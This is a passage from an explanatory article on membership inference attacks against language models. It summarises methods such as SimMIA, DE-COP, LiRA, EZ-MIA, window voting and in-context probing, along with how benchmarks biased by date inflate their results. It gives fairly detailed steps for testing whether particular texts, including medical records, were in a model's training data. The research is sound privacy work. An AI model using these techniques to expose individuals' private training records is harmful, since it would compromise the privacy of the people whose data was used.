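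Kim and colleagues then built OLMoMIA, a benchmark based on the published training order of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its members come from the first 100,000 training steps, and its non-members from steps after 400,000, which the tested versions had not yet reached. When they drew texts at random from each period, EM-MIA had an AUC of 0.51, and ReCaLL with known non-members had 0.50. When they instead drew members and non-members from clusters with very different content, EM-MIA reached at least 0.97. The models were the same in both tests, so the high score came from the choice of texts.

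### Sampling one word at a time

All these attacks need token probabilities. SimMIA, from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* by Yi and Li (2026), estimates something similar from repeated replies:

1. The attacker gives the model the first word of the text and asks for the next word, then gives it the first two words, and so on. The model always sees the true text so far, even if its earlier replies were wrong.
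2. At each position, the attacker collects several replies. Yi and Li used 100 for most open models and 10 for commercial ones.
3. A separate program turns each reply and the true word into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. Each reply receives a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the attacker averages the scores at each position.
4. The attacker repeats the procedure with several known non-members in front of the text.
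5. The attacker divides each position's score with the prefix by its score without it, averages these ratios and reverses the sign:

SimMIA = −average of (similarity with prefix / similarity without prefix)

SimMIA samples ten replies for each next word in a passage and scores them by their similarity to the real word. If the real text is "My sister keeps two grey geese", the reply "geese" after "grey" scores 1 and "ducks" earns partial credit. Partial credit matters because ten replies may not include the exact word even if the model gives it a fairly high probability. SimMIA also runs the test with a prefix added before the passage and, as in ReCaLL, counts a larger drop in the score as evidence of membership. An earlier method, SaMIA, samples whole continuations and counts the word sequences they share with the real ending, but a continuation that diverges early reveals little about later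 words. SimMIA avoids this problem by sampling each word after the real text that precedes it, but this takes many queries. A 32-word passage requires 31 × 10 × 2 = 620 replies from a commercial model, because each word after the first needs ten replies with the prefix and ten without it.

Yi and Li also built WikiMIA-25, a benchmark for newer models. Its members are Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are texts about events added between March and September 2025. They sampled 120 texts from each group to test commercial models, setting some aside for the prefix. The table shows the AUC for each model.

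| Model | SaMIA | SimMIA | SimMIA counting only exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Yi and Li report 0.82 for SimMIA on GPT-5-Chat in another comparison, so small differences in the table mean little. The companies have not confirmed that the older texts were in their training data, although this is a fairly safe assumption for Wikipedia.

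The age of the texts is a more serious problem. On the original WikiMIA, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.75 with a Pythia model. When Yi and Li took the prefix from MIMIR's Wikipedia non-members, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. They conclude that the prefix should come from the same domain as the candidate texts, but both prefixes were Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on. An obvious difference is age, since MIMIR's texts date from 2020 or earlier. If any unfamiliar text could disturb memorised passages, the older pages should have worked too.

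SimMIA also averaged 0.69 to 0.71 on MIMIR, which does not separate members from non-members by date. However, Yi and Li used a version that leaves out non-members whose wording overlaps heavily with the training data, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The plain loss scored slightly higher on the same models, at 0.72 to 0.74.

### Picking out the true passage

A quiz attack tests a model with direct questions. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show a model a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases and ask which is the original. Models tend to pick some answer positions more often than others, so the researchers repeat each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. A book with 30 passages produces 720 answers. They compare the share of correct answers with the model's results on books published too recently for it to have trained on them.

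The DE-COP benchmark, BookTection, contains 165 books. The suspected members are older books, many of them bestsellers, and the non-members appeared in 2023 or later. DE-COP had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.97 on four open models from Mistral and Meta, and 0.86 on GPT-3, where cost limited the test to 70 books. On the suspected books, ChatGPT chose the true passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%, compared with 25% for guessing. Asking these models to continue a passage from its first 32 tokens worked for at most 8% of passages, so a model can often pick out wording that it does not reproduce on request.

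Duarte and colleagues gave the same quiz to ten people, who averaged 34% and did better on the recent books. Worse paraphrases of the older books are therefore unlikely to explain the models' results. Claude 2.1's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude 2.0, so Claude 2.1 may have been recognising text from its own model family as well as text from the books.

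### Asking about the facts

*Pop Quiz Attack*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), tests a model's recall of a record's facts instead of its wording. GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions about the record, such as a television series' viewer rating, each with four options. The attacker labels the record a member if the target model answers at least two correctly. The rule is lenient, because random guessing would meet it about 26% of the time.

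Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and four open models on security news, manga listings, film and television records, and synthetic patient records. All four collections appeared after the models' original training data ended. The researchers fine-tuned each model on half of a collection and used the other half as non-members. The average AUC was 0.873. Questions about text worked better than questions about numbers, with an AUC of 0.88 compared with 0.76 on the film and television records.

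The even split avoids a difference in date between the two groups, but the training was extreme, with the open models going through the records 100 times, or 200 times in one case. The result shows that a quiz can detect facts repeated many times in training, but it is little evidence that a quiz can detect a record that appeared once during pretraining.

### Knowing a text without having trained on it

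A model can learn what happens in a novel from reviews and summaries, and some of its exact wording from quotations, without training on the novel itself. Either kind of source can affect Pop Quiz results, because a correct answer about a series' rating may come from any page that mentions the rating. Summaries affect DE-COP less because they rarely preserve a passage's wording, but quotations can still affect it. ChatGPT identified the true passage from *The Hobbit* nearly 80% of the time, but readers have quoted that book online for decades. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that quotations and discussion of famous books could have raised their scores.

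None of these studies removed quotations and summaries from the training data. A matched comparison can still limit the effect of this material, because other sources are then about equally likely to cover both groups.

| Study and test | How the groups differ | Are other sources likely to cover both groups equally? |
|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-2 | Two halves of each collection | Yes, roughly |
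| Xie and colleagues, WikiMIA | Date | No |
| Kim and colleagues, random texts from OLMo's data | Position in the training order | Yes, roughly |
| Yi and Li, WikiMIA-25 | Date | No |
| Duarte and colleagues, BookTection | Date, and probably fame | No |
| Chen and colleagues, Pop Quiz | Two halves of each collection | Yes, roughly |

Even a fair split balances members and non-members only on average, so a particular non-member may still be widely quoted. Someone investigating a single famous novel would need comparison novels of similar age and fame that the developer had left out of the training data, and those may be impossible to find. They could instead test the model on passages that no one appears to have quoted online. If the model did well, it would be unlikely to have learned the passages from quotations, but the result would not show whether it had trained on a licensed copy or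 a pirated one.

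## Do the attacks work on pretrained models?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a broad collection of text, often trillions of tokens. Developers usually train on most of that text about once. A novelist who suspects a company of using her book, or a researcher worried about leaked exam questions, is mostly asking about this stage. For several years, published results on attacks against pretrained models conflicted. ReCaLL, for example, had an AUC of about 0.9 on one benchmark and barely beat guessing on another. Much of the conflict came from the texts that researchers had used as non-members.

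### Non-members from a later date

WikiMIA's non-members are at least six years newer than its members. This gap makes it certain that they are non-members, but it also means an attack can score well by detecting a page's age.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using two sets of non-members. One set came from the held-out portion of the Pile, the dataset Pythia was trained on, and had the same sources and period as the members. The other consisted of Wikipedia pages created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model on Wikipedia text.

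| Attack | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Zlib score | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Reference ratio | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model, the attacks and the source of the members are the same in both columns, so the improvement can't come from anything the model memorised about the members. On the Pile as a whole, the best attack on this model reached an AUC of 0.558. Only GitHub code gave AUCs above 0.6, with a maximum of 0.72.

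Duan and colleagues traced the effect of dates to shared wording. Writers quote each other and reuse standard phrases, so on average more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out page from the same period also occur in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the later pages. Text with fewer such sequences tends to be harder for a model to predict. To test this explanation, they kept only the Pile non-members with an overlap of 20% or less. The loss attack's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers, even though these non-members came from the Pile's held-out portion.

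Duan and colleagues think large models are hard to attack partly because training for only one pass over a huge collection leaves little trace of any single text. They tested this on a separate family of models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of passes over the same kind of web text. The attacks' AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

They also question what counts as a member when so much text overlaps. In one experiment, they replaced one random token in each training text and treated the altered texts as non-members. A reference-based attack, with its threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary non-members, flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. Someone who tests a badly scanned copy of a book might therefore get a misleadingly low score, even if the model was trained on a clean copy.

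### Beating the attacks without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested "blind" attacks, which use only the texts in a benchmark, without querying the model. For WikiMIA, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on 80% of the pages and tested it on the rest. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 94.7% of members. The best published attack on the benchmark, Min-K%++, identified 43.2% using the model's token probabilities. Even a crude rule that classifies a page as a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023 identified 52.3%.

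Blind attacks, which never query the model, beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks tested, one of them made of image captions, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. In one benchmark, the members were scientific papers from the whole history of the arXiv repository, and the non-members were papers from March 2023. The blind attack used only the years in each paper's citations. A paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is probably old, and every old paper in this benchmark is a member. This rule caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best published attack caught 5.9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

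Narrowing the gap in dates did not fully solve the problem. In another benchmark, the members came from February 2023 and the non-members from March. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline. A blind attack based on individual words identified 2.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack with access to a model.

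These experiments do not rule out that the published attacks extracted some information from the models, because an attack could in principle use both real evidence of training and differences in date. But a benchmark cannot show that an attack used such evidence if a word counter does better than the attack on it. Das and colleagues expected BookTection, the set of books behind DE-COP, to have the same flaw, though they did not test it.

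### Splitting by training order

Das and colleagues recommended models whose developers had set aside a random test portion before training, and named the Pile as an example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, point out that deduplication can make even the Pile's training and held-out portions differ. If two copies of a rare page land in the training portion, deduplication removes one, but both survive in the held-out portion if researchers check it only against the training data. MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, has this problem. Wang and colleagues cite work by Matthieu Meeus and others in which a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some MIMIR splits.

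CheckMIABench uses the order of training instead. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts a model processes before and after any given step are random samples of the same collection. Wang and colleagues used each Pythia model as saved at step 97,000, shortly before the first pass through the data ended at about step 98,500. The members are texts processed before step 97,000, and the non-members are texts processed between then and the end of that pass. Kim and colleagues had built OLMoMIA on the same idea, but Wang and colleagues also ran blind classifiers as a check. These scored between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, so they could not tell members from non-members by the texts alone.

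Wang and colleagues ran six published attacks, including Min-K%, Min-K%++, the zlib score and ReCaLL, on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, ReCaLL had the highest AUC of the five attacks tested, at 0.521.

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, however, the standard error of each AUC is about 0.013, so the test would often miss a true AUC of 0.52. Banaei and colleagues measured 0.519 for the plain loss on 4,832 matched pairs, a large enough sample to distinguish that score from guessing. The two results are therefore compatible. For someone who wants to test one text, an AUC of 0.52 is little better than guessing.

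Some careful work still finds higher scores. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and where possible on quality and date, in nine kinds of training data. A blind word counter scored 0.50 on average, but the simple zlib score, the best of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, averaged 0.68 across four OLMo 2 models. Much of that average came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than the other data. On ordinary pretraining data, the zlib score averaged 0.59.

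Even 0.59 may be too high. Shi, Xiang and colleagues kept only non-members that shared less than 20% of their 13-token sequences with the training data, and Duan and colleagues had found that a similar filter raised AUCs considerably. Shi, Xiang and colleagues also did not match the texts on difficulty. When Banaei and colleagues did, the zlib score fell to 0.517 on a model from the same family.

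### The strongest attack at scale

Most of the attacks in these comparisons use little compute, so their poor results don't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed. Hayes and colleagues tested a stronger attack, LiRA, in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (final version 2025). LiRA compares a text's loss under the target model with its loss under many other models, some trained with the text and some without it. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large public collection of web text. Each text had an even chance of being a member, so the attack could not rely on differences in date or topic between members and non-members.

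In ordinary training, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.553. The researchers had expected similar scores at all sizes and have no firm explanation for the differences. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, detection improved steadily with model size.

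Training on more text per parameter probably makes the attack harder, at least beyond a certain point. For models with 140 million parameters, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million training texts and was below 0.7 both with very few texts and with 10 million. Banaei and colleagues experimented on OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on roughly 4,000 tokens per parameter, 200 times the ratio that Hayes and colleagues used.

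Repeating the data had a much clearer effect. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for a single pass over its full set of texts, and another of the same design for two passes over half of them. The total amount of training was equal, but the AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. In a separate run of ten passes with a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

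An attack can also have a respectable average score when many of its individual predictions are close to arbitrary. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same set of about half a million texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the texts. They attacked all 127 with one set of reference models. The AUC hardly varied, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

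Verdicts on individual texts varied a great deal between models. At a 2% false-positive rate, the verdicts for 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, with the attack flagging the text in roughly 41% to 59% of the models. Widening that range to 27% to 73% raises the share of members to 39.8%. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags were still statistically indistinguishable from coin flips.

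A real attacker has one target model and cannot see what would have happened with another seed. In a separate analysis, Hayes and colleagues found that texts from near the end of a training run were easier to identify. A correct flag may therefore depend on when the text happened to come up in training, which may explain part of the instability. For a judge or a patient, this is a further problem on top of the low precision of most flags, because the attack's result could reverse if the same company trained again on the same letters.

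A text's membership score was also a poor guide to whether the model would reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was about 0.7%, and for most texts it was below 1 in 10⁴³. A membership test can therefore detect a text that is practically impossible to extract. The comparison covers one small model after one pass through its data, so it doesn't rule out a closer link in models that memorise more.

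### A twin for OLMo 2

Hayes and colleagues trained small models with a simplified recipe, while Banaei and colleagues followed an official recipe in their coin-flip experiment with OLMo 2 1B. They repeated mid-training, the stage that follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. A random seed fixes the order of the data in this stage, so the researchers could rebuild the developer's sequence of 12.2 million chunks and replace 24,081 of them with their own documents. The developer's released model, trained from the same seed on the original sequence, serves as a control.

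The matched pairs came mainly from scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For documents meant to be new to the model, the researchers searched the earlier training data for matching passages of 40 words or more and removed any that turned up. They then compared the inserted document in each pair with its held-out partner:

gain = average log-probability per token under the new model − the same average under the twin

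effect of membership = gain of the inserted document − gain of its held-out partner

Subtracting the partner's gain corrects for the model's training on similar texts. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.042 per token, and insertion added another 0.023. An attacker who compared the two models without held-out papers would attribute the whole 0.065 to membership and overstate its effect almost threefold. Held-out Wikipedia pages and forum posts gained less, 0.011 and 0.007 per token. Papers made up 90% of the inserted text, which probably explains why they gained the most.

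On the 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and inserted once, the average effect was 0.022, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. Training on a text once therefore leaves a measurable trace, but using that trace to tell whether a particular document was in the training data is much harder. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. The standard deviation across pairs is 0.031, larger than the average effect, so members and non-members overlap heavily. Adding Min-K% to the comparison raised the AUC to 0.816 and the share caught to 5.0%.

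Attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of guessing, and none caught more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Together with the results from the twin, this helps explain the near-chance scores in earlier studies. The model had retained something about the texts, but attacks without a reference model mostly failed to detect it. Even with an ideal comparison model, the attack recovered too little to support an accusation about most single documents.

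The researchers also tried to compile a list of member documents in which no more than about 5% of the entries were wrong. With the plain reference ratio, they could not list any documents, even when half of the candidates were members. With the standardised ratio, which allows for the noise in each document's score, they listed 54 of the 4,832 members on average, along with 3 non-members. When only 5% of the candidates were members, they could list almost none with this ratio.

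### Thirteen pairs instead of one document

The same weak evidence adds up quickly over a collection. Averaging the effect over n pairs leaves its expected size unchanged but divides the random variation by √n. The strength of the evidence, measured in standard errors, is therefore:

strength = (0.0221 / 0.0309) × √n ≈ 0.71 × √n

Suppose an investigator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants to detect real training 80% of the time. According to standard statistical tables, the required strength is then about 2.5, and solving for n gives between 12 and 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues confirmed by resampling their data that 13 pairs are enough. With the standardised ratio, 7 are enough.

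The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the reference model. It is 14 with a separate run of the developer's recipe on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version of the model from before mid-training.

Matching the suspect texts with similar non-members matters as much as the reference. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 papers that they had never inserted into the training data, using forum posts as the non-members. The test wrongly declared the papers to be training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because training on other papers had improved the model's predictions on these 13 but not on the posts. A bigger collection would make such an error look more certain, since averaging reduces random variation but not a consistent difference between the groups. A publisher with a few dozen titles may therefore have a better chance than a single author of detecting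 that a model trained on its books, provided that it can find comparable titles that the developer left out. The difficulty of finding such titles is also the main obstacle to using this kind of test as legal proof.

### Repetition, forgetting and later training

Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers several times. The table gives the share caught at a threshold set on papers alone, so the figure for one copy is higher than the 3.8% for all documents together.

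| Copies in training | Effect per token | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies and has not levelled off at 32. Most members become detectable somewhere between four and eight copies. The percentages for repeated papers are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and the threshold depended on one or two non-members. Even at eight copies, only 13% of flags would be correct if an investigator searched a large collection in which 0.2% of the texts were members.

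The result still matters for real training data, because popular passages appear on many websites. A widely quoted poem is far easier to attack than a private letter that appeared once.

The traces that documents leave in a model fade as training continues. Banaei and colleagues found this by scoring every document on 24 saved versions of the model. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 mid-training updates reached an average effect of 0.084 soon after insertion and kept at most 21% of it. Those inserted after update 20,000 reached only 0.022 but kept 82%. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so early and late documents were about equally detectable in the finished model, and testing only that model would have missed the fading.

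The two tendencies nearly cancel because the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, falls steadily to zero in this stage. An early document has a strong effect on the weights, but later training erases most of it. A late document has a weak effect, with little training left to erase it. With another schedule, either early or late documents could be easier to identify, and in the models of Hayes and colleagues the late ones were.

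Before release, developers usually post-train a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Banaei and colleagues applied the official post-training procedure to both the new model and its twin, training them first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on tasks whose results a program can check. At the point that matches the released chat model, 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.7%.

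Post-training did change which documents stood out. The effects measured on individual pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so the attack might identify some documents only in the base model and others only in the chat model.

### Why forum posts are easier than papers

The overall figure of 3.8% combines kinds of text with very different results. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind, the attack caught 52% of the Stack Exchange posts (AUC 0.962) and 5.5% of the full scientific papers (AUC 0.718) at a 1% false-positive rate. The model hadn't learned more from the posts, or learned them more exactly, even though they are short and often formulaic. The average effect was 0.025 per token for posts and 0.023 for papers.

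The scores vary more among papers than among posts. If the scores followed bell curves, these AUCs would imply a standard deviation of about 0.010 for posts and 0.028 for papers. A shift of 0.025 is easy to see among posts, because their scores otherwise hardly differ between the two models, but a shift of the same size is obscured by the variation from one paper to the next. Formulaic posts may vary less because the model already predicts their standard phrasing well, whether or not it was trained on a particular post.

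But the experiment's design probably contributes too. Most of the inserted text was scientific, and training on it affected the held-out papers unevenly. The researchers say they cannot fully separate this effect from a natural difference between papers and posts. An experiment that inserted mostly forum posts might make posts harder to identify.

Among papers of at least 4,096 tokens, scoring only the first 16 tokens gave an AUC of 0.587, compared with 0.726 for the first 4,096, so shortness by itself is no advantage. Text beyond 4,096 tokens added almost nothing. Hayes and colleagues also found that the members easiest to identify in their web collection tended to be long. More tokens average out the noise within a document but not the differences between documents, which are the larger source of variation among papers.

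Post-training also narrowed the gap between forum posts and papers. The AUC for posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for papers rose slightly to 0.737. Someone with access only to a released chat model therefore can't assume that posts will be much easier to classify than papers. Setting a separate threshold for posts also requires similar posts that the developer did not train on.

### What a larger model might change

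OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than current commercial models, and the evidence on how size affects the attacks is mixed. Duan and colleagues found that the reference ratio's AUC on the Pile rose from 0.511 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.558 for the largest. Shi, Xiang and colleagues found that average scores on OLMo 2 improved between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. Hayes and colleagues saw attack success rise steadily with model size only when the amount of training text stayed fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more text. The 3.8% figure could therefore be too low for a bigger model, but none of these experiments suggests that size alone would make single texts easy to identify.

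Some features of the OLMo 2 experiment favoured the attacker. Each inserted document began at the start of a training chunk, where the attack also began scoring it, while documents in ordinary training data can begin anywhere in a chunk. The best reference model was one that no outsider could obtain. Other features put the attacker at a disadvantage. The researchers did not try attacks that use the model's gradients or internal activity, and they inserted thousands of documents at once, which created variation that a single added document would not.

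They also lacked the computing power to repeat the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining that came before. Far more training would have followed a text that appeared once in that stage, but the text might also have left a stronger trace at first if the learning rate was higher then. The experiment does not directly measure how much of that trace would remain.

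## Why are fine-tuned models easier to attack?

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a particular job through a further, usually much shorter, round of training. For example, a clinic that wants help with patients' letters would probably download an open model, such as one from Meta's Llama family, and train it on a few thousand letters and replies.

Those letters are much easier to detect than they would be in a pretraining collection. The dataset is small, so each letter makes up a larger share of the training, and often no later training follows to overwrite its effect. Developers also tend to train on the data several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, trained GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on news articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, their attack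 identified 54% of members after one pass through the data and 90% after three. If the fine-tuned model was built on an open model, an attacker can also download that base model, the model before fine-tuning, and use it as a reference model. It is a good substitute for the best reference model in the OLMo 2 experiment, which no outsider could obtain.

### What the base model's loss removes

Suppose an attacker tests three letters against the clinic's model. The losses are invented.

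| Letter | In the fine-tuning data? | Loss under the base model | Loss under the fine-tuned model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bakery letter to the clinic | Yes | 3.10 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| A routine request for a repeat prescription | No | 2.20 | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| A complaint to a garage | No | 2.60 | 2.58 | 0.02 |

A plain loss attack would rank the prescription request first because it is the easiest of the three to predict. Subtracting the base model's loss leaves only the change due to fine-tuning, and the bakery letter then ranks first.

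But the prescription request also gained 0.35, because the model had learned from other letters how patients write to clinics. Being in the data therefore explains only about 0.25 of the bakery letter's 0.60 gain.

In real models, this general learning can account for most of the reduction in loss. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with three passes over 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of Khan Academy, an educational website. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on the training lessons and 0.331 on unseen ones. Membership therefore added only 0.062, although this is almost three times the effect of a single exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. The newer attacks are mostly ways to separate this small extra reduction from the general one.

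### Counting small changes instead of averaging them

An average is a poor tool for this because a few tokens can dominate it. Fine-tuning on lessons makes some technical terms vastly more predictable, in members and non-members alike. Chen, Du and colleagues therefore replaced the average with votes:

1. Compute every token's loss under the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. Slide a window over the text. Each position of the window counts as a vote for membership if the total loss inside it is lower under the fine-tuned model.
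3. Take the share of votes for membership, and average it over ten window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens.

Suppose fine-tuning reduces the losses on a non-member's six tokens by 6.0, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, where a negative number means that the loss rose. A member's reductions are 0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.88 and 0.15, so the non-member wrongly ranks as more likely to be a member. If each overlapping window of two tokens instead votes for membership when its average loss falls, the non-member gets one vote out of five and the member gets all five.

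On the Khan Academy lessons, this method raised the AUC from 0.703 for the reference ratio to 0.837, and the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.7% to 14.6%. Chen, Du and colleagues found that the largest changes in loss were scattered through the texts almost at random, although they present the method as a search for local bursts of memorisation. When they kept the windows but dropped the voting, the AUC fell to 0.705, so the votes probably matter more than the search for clusters.

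They also found that members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. The attack by Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, called EZ-MIA, relies on a related pattern. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice for the next token is wrong. At each position, a training step pushes up the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If p is 0.9, the push is 0.1, but if p is 0.02, the push is 0.98. Training on a text should therefore leave its strongest trace where the model was doing badly, even if the correct token still does not reach first place. The score is:

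EZ = total rise in log-probability at the wrong positions / total fall in log-probability at the wrong positions

The rises and falls are relative to the base model. If the rises sum to 6 and the falls to 2, the score is 3. The attacker runs the text once through each model, without training any model.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski tested the attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of three collections, cut into passages of 128 tokens. With GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, it identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the reference ratio. In a separate test with texts of any length, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members, which suggests that false positives are more likely for short texts such as a brief letter.

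Other researchers train a classifier instead of designing a score by hand. An attacker who fine-tunes public models knows which texts were used, and so can create as many labelled examples as needed. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text. For each token, they recorded 154 numbers describing the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its base, and trained a small classifier, LT-MIA, on these sequences. They then tested it on models that were not used to train it.

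On seven new standard transformer models, LT-MIA identified 37.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 23.0% for EZ-MIA. It did even better on three models with different internal designs. This shows that the trace does not depend on the transformer design, but it does not mean that the classifier is better suited to the other designs. The plain loss attack also had a higher AUC on Mamba, one of the three, than on the transformers (0.867 compared with 0.622), so Mamba had probably just memorised more. In every design, the numbers that compared the two models mattered most to the classifier's results. A real attacker would need both models' scores for the whole vocabulary, which few commercial services provide.

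### Attacking without the exact base model

An attacker may not know which base model a company started from. When Chen, Du and colleagues used a Pythia model half the target's size as the reference, their attack caught 7.7% of members instead of 14.6%. With GPT-J, which is from another model family, it caught 4.4%.

In-context probing needs no reference model. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that training has diminishing returns. When they briefly trained a fine-tuned model further on a mixture of members and non-members, the loss fell by an average of 0.125 for members and 0.368 for non-members, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the members.

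An outsider cannot train the clinic's model further, but can put a hint in the prompt. The hint may be a similar question and answer from public data, or the tested record itself with part of its answer hidden. The attacker tries several hints, measures how much each one raises the log-probability of the true answer, and keeps the largest gain. A small gain suggests membership. ReCaLL also puts text in front of the tested record, but it uses unrelated text and measures how much the record's log-probability drops. The gain from a hint is only a rough substitute for the gain from real training. In one test, the correlation between the two was 0.55.

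Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two passes on HealthcareMagic, a collection of medical questions and answers. In-context probing had an AUC of 0.942 and caught 17.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A comparison with the base model's average loss had an AUC of 0.796 and caught 1.8% at the same rate. A classifier given only the words of the texts had an AUC of 0.485, so members and non-members did not differ in any obvious way. The Llama model had been trained to follow instructions, which probably made it better at using hints; on the version without that training, the attack's AUC was 0.763. When Lu and colleagues adapted the attack to a service that returns only text, its AUC on the instruction-following model was still 0.914.

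### How far to trust a flag

The table collects results at low false-positive rates. The data and models differ, so it does not rank the attacks.

| Attack | Target model and data | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window votes | Pythia 2.8B, synthetic lessons | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| Window votes | GPT-J 6B, synthetic lessons | 56.6% | 20.9% |
| EZ-MIA | GPT-2, Wikipedia | 66.3% | 14.0% |
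| EZ-MIA | GPT-2, BBC news | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| LT-MIA | Seven transformers, average of four collections | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| LT-MIA | Mamba 2.8B, average of four collections | 56.9% | 24.0% |
| In-context probing | Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 17.2% | Not given |
| In-context probing | Llama 3.2 3B, news | 51.8% | Not given |

These rates are far above the 3.8% for single documents in OLMo 2, but when members are rare, most of the candidates an attack flags can still be non-members. If 1 candidate in 500 were a member, and an attack caught 82.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, only about 14% of the candidates it flagged would be members. With the stricter threshold, which catches 33.1% of members, the share would be about 40%.

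Fine-tuning does not always make a model easy to attack. GPT-2 leaked heavily in the EZ-MIA experiments, but the window attack had an AUC of only 0.505 against a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the synthetic lessons. Chen, Du and colleagues attribute this to the small model memorising little of a complex dataset. An attack's result on one model and dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

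### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them:

new weights = original weights + B × A

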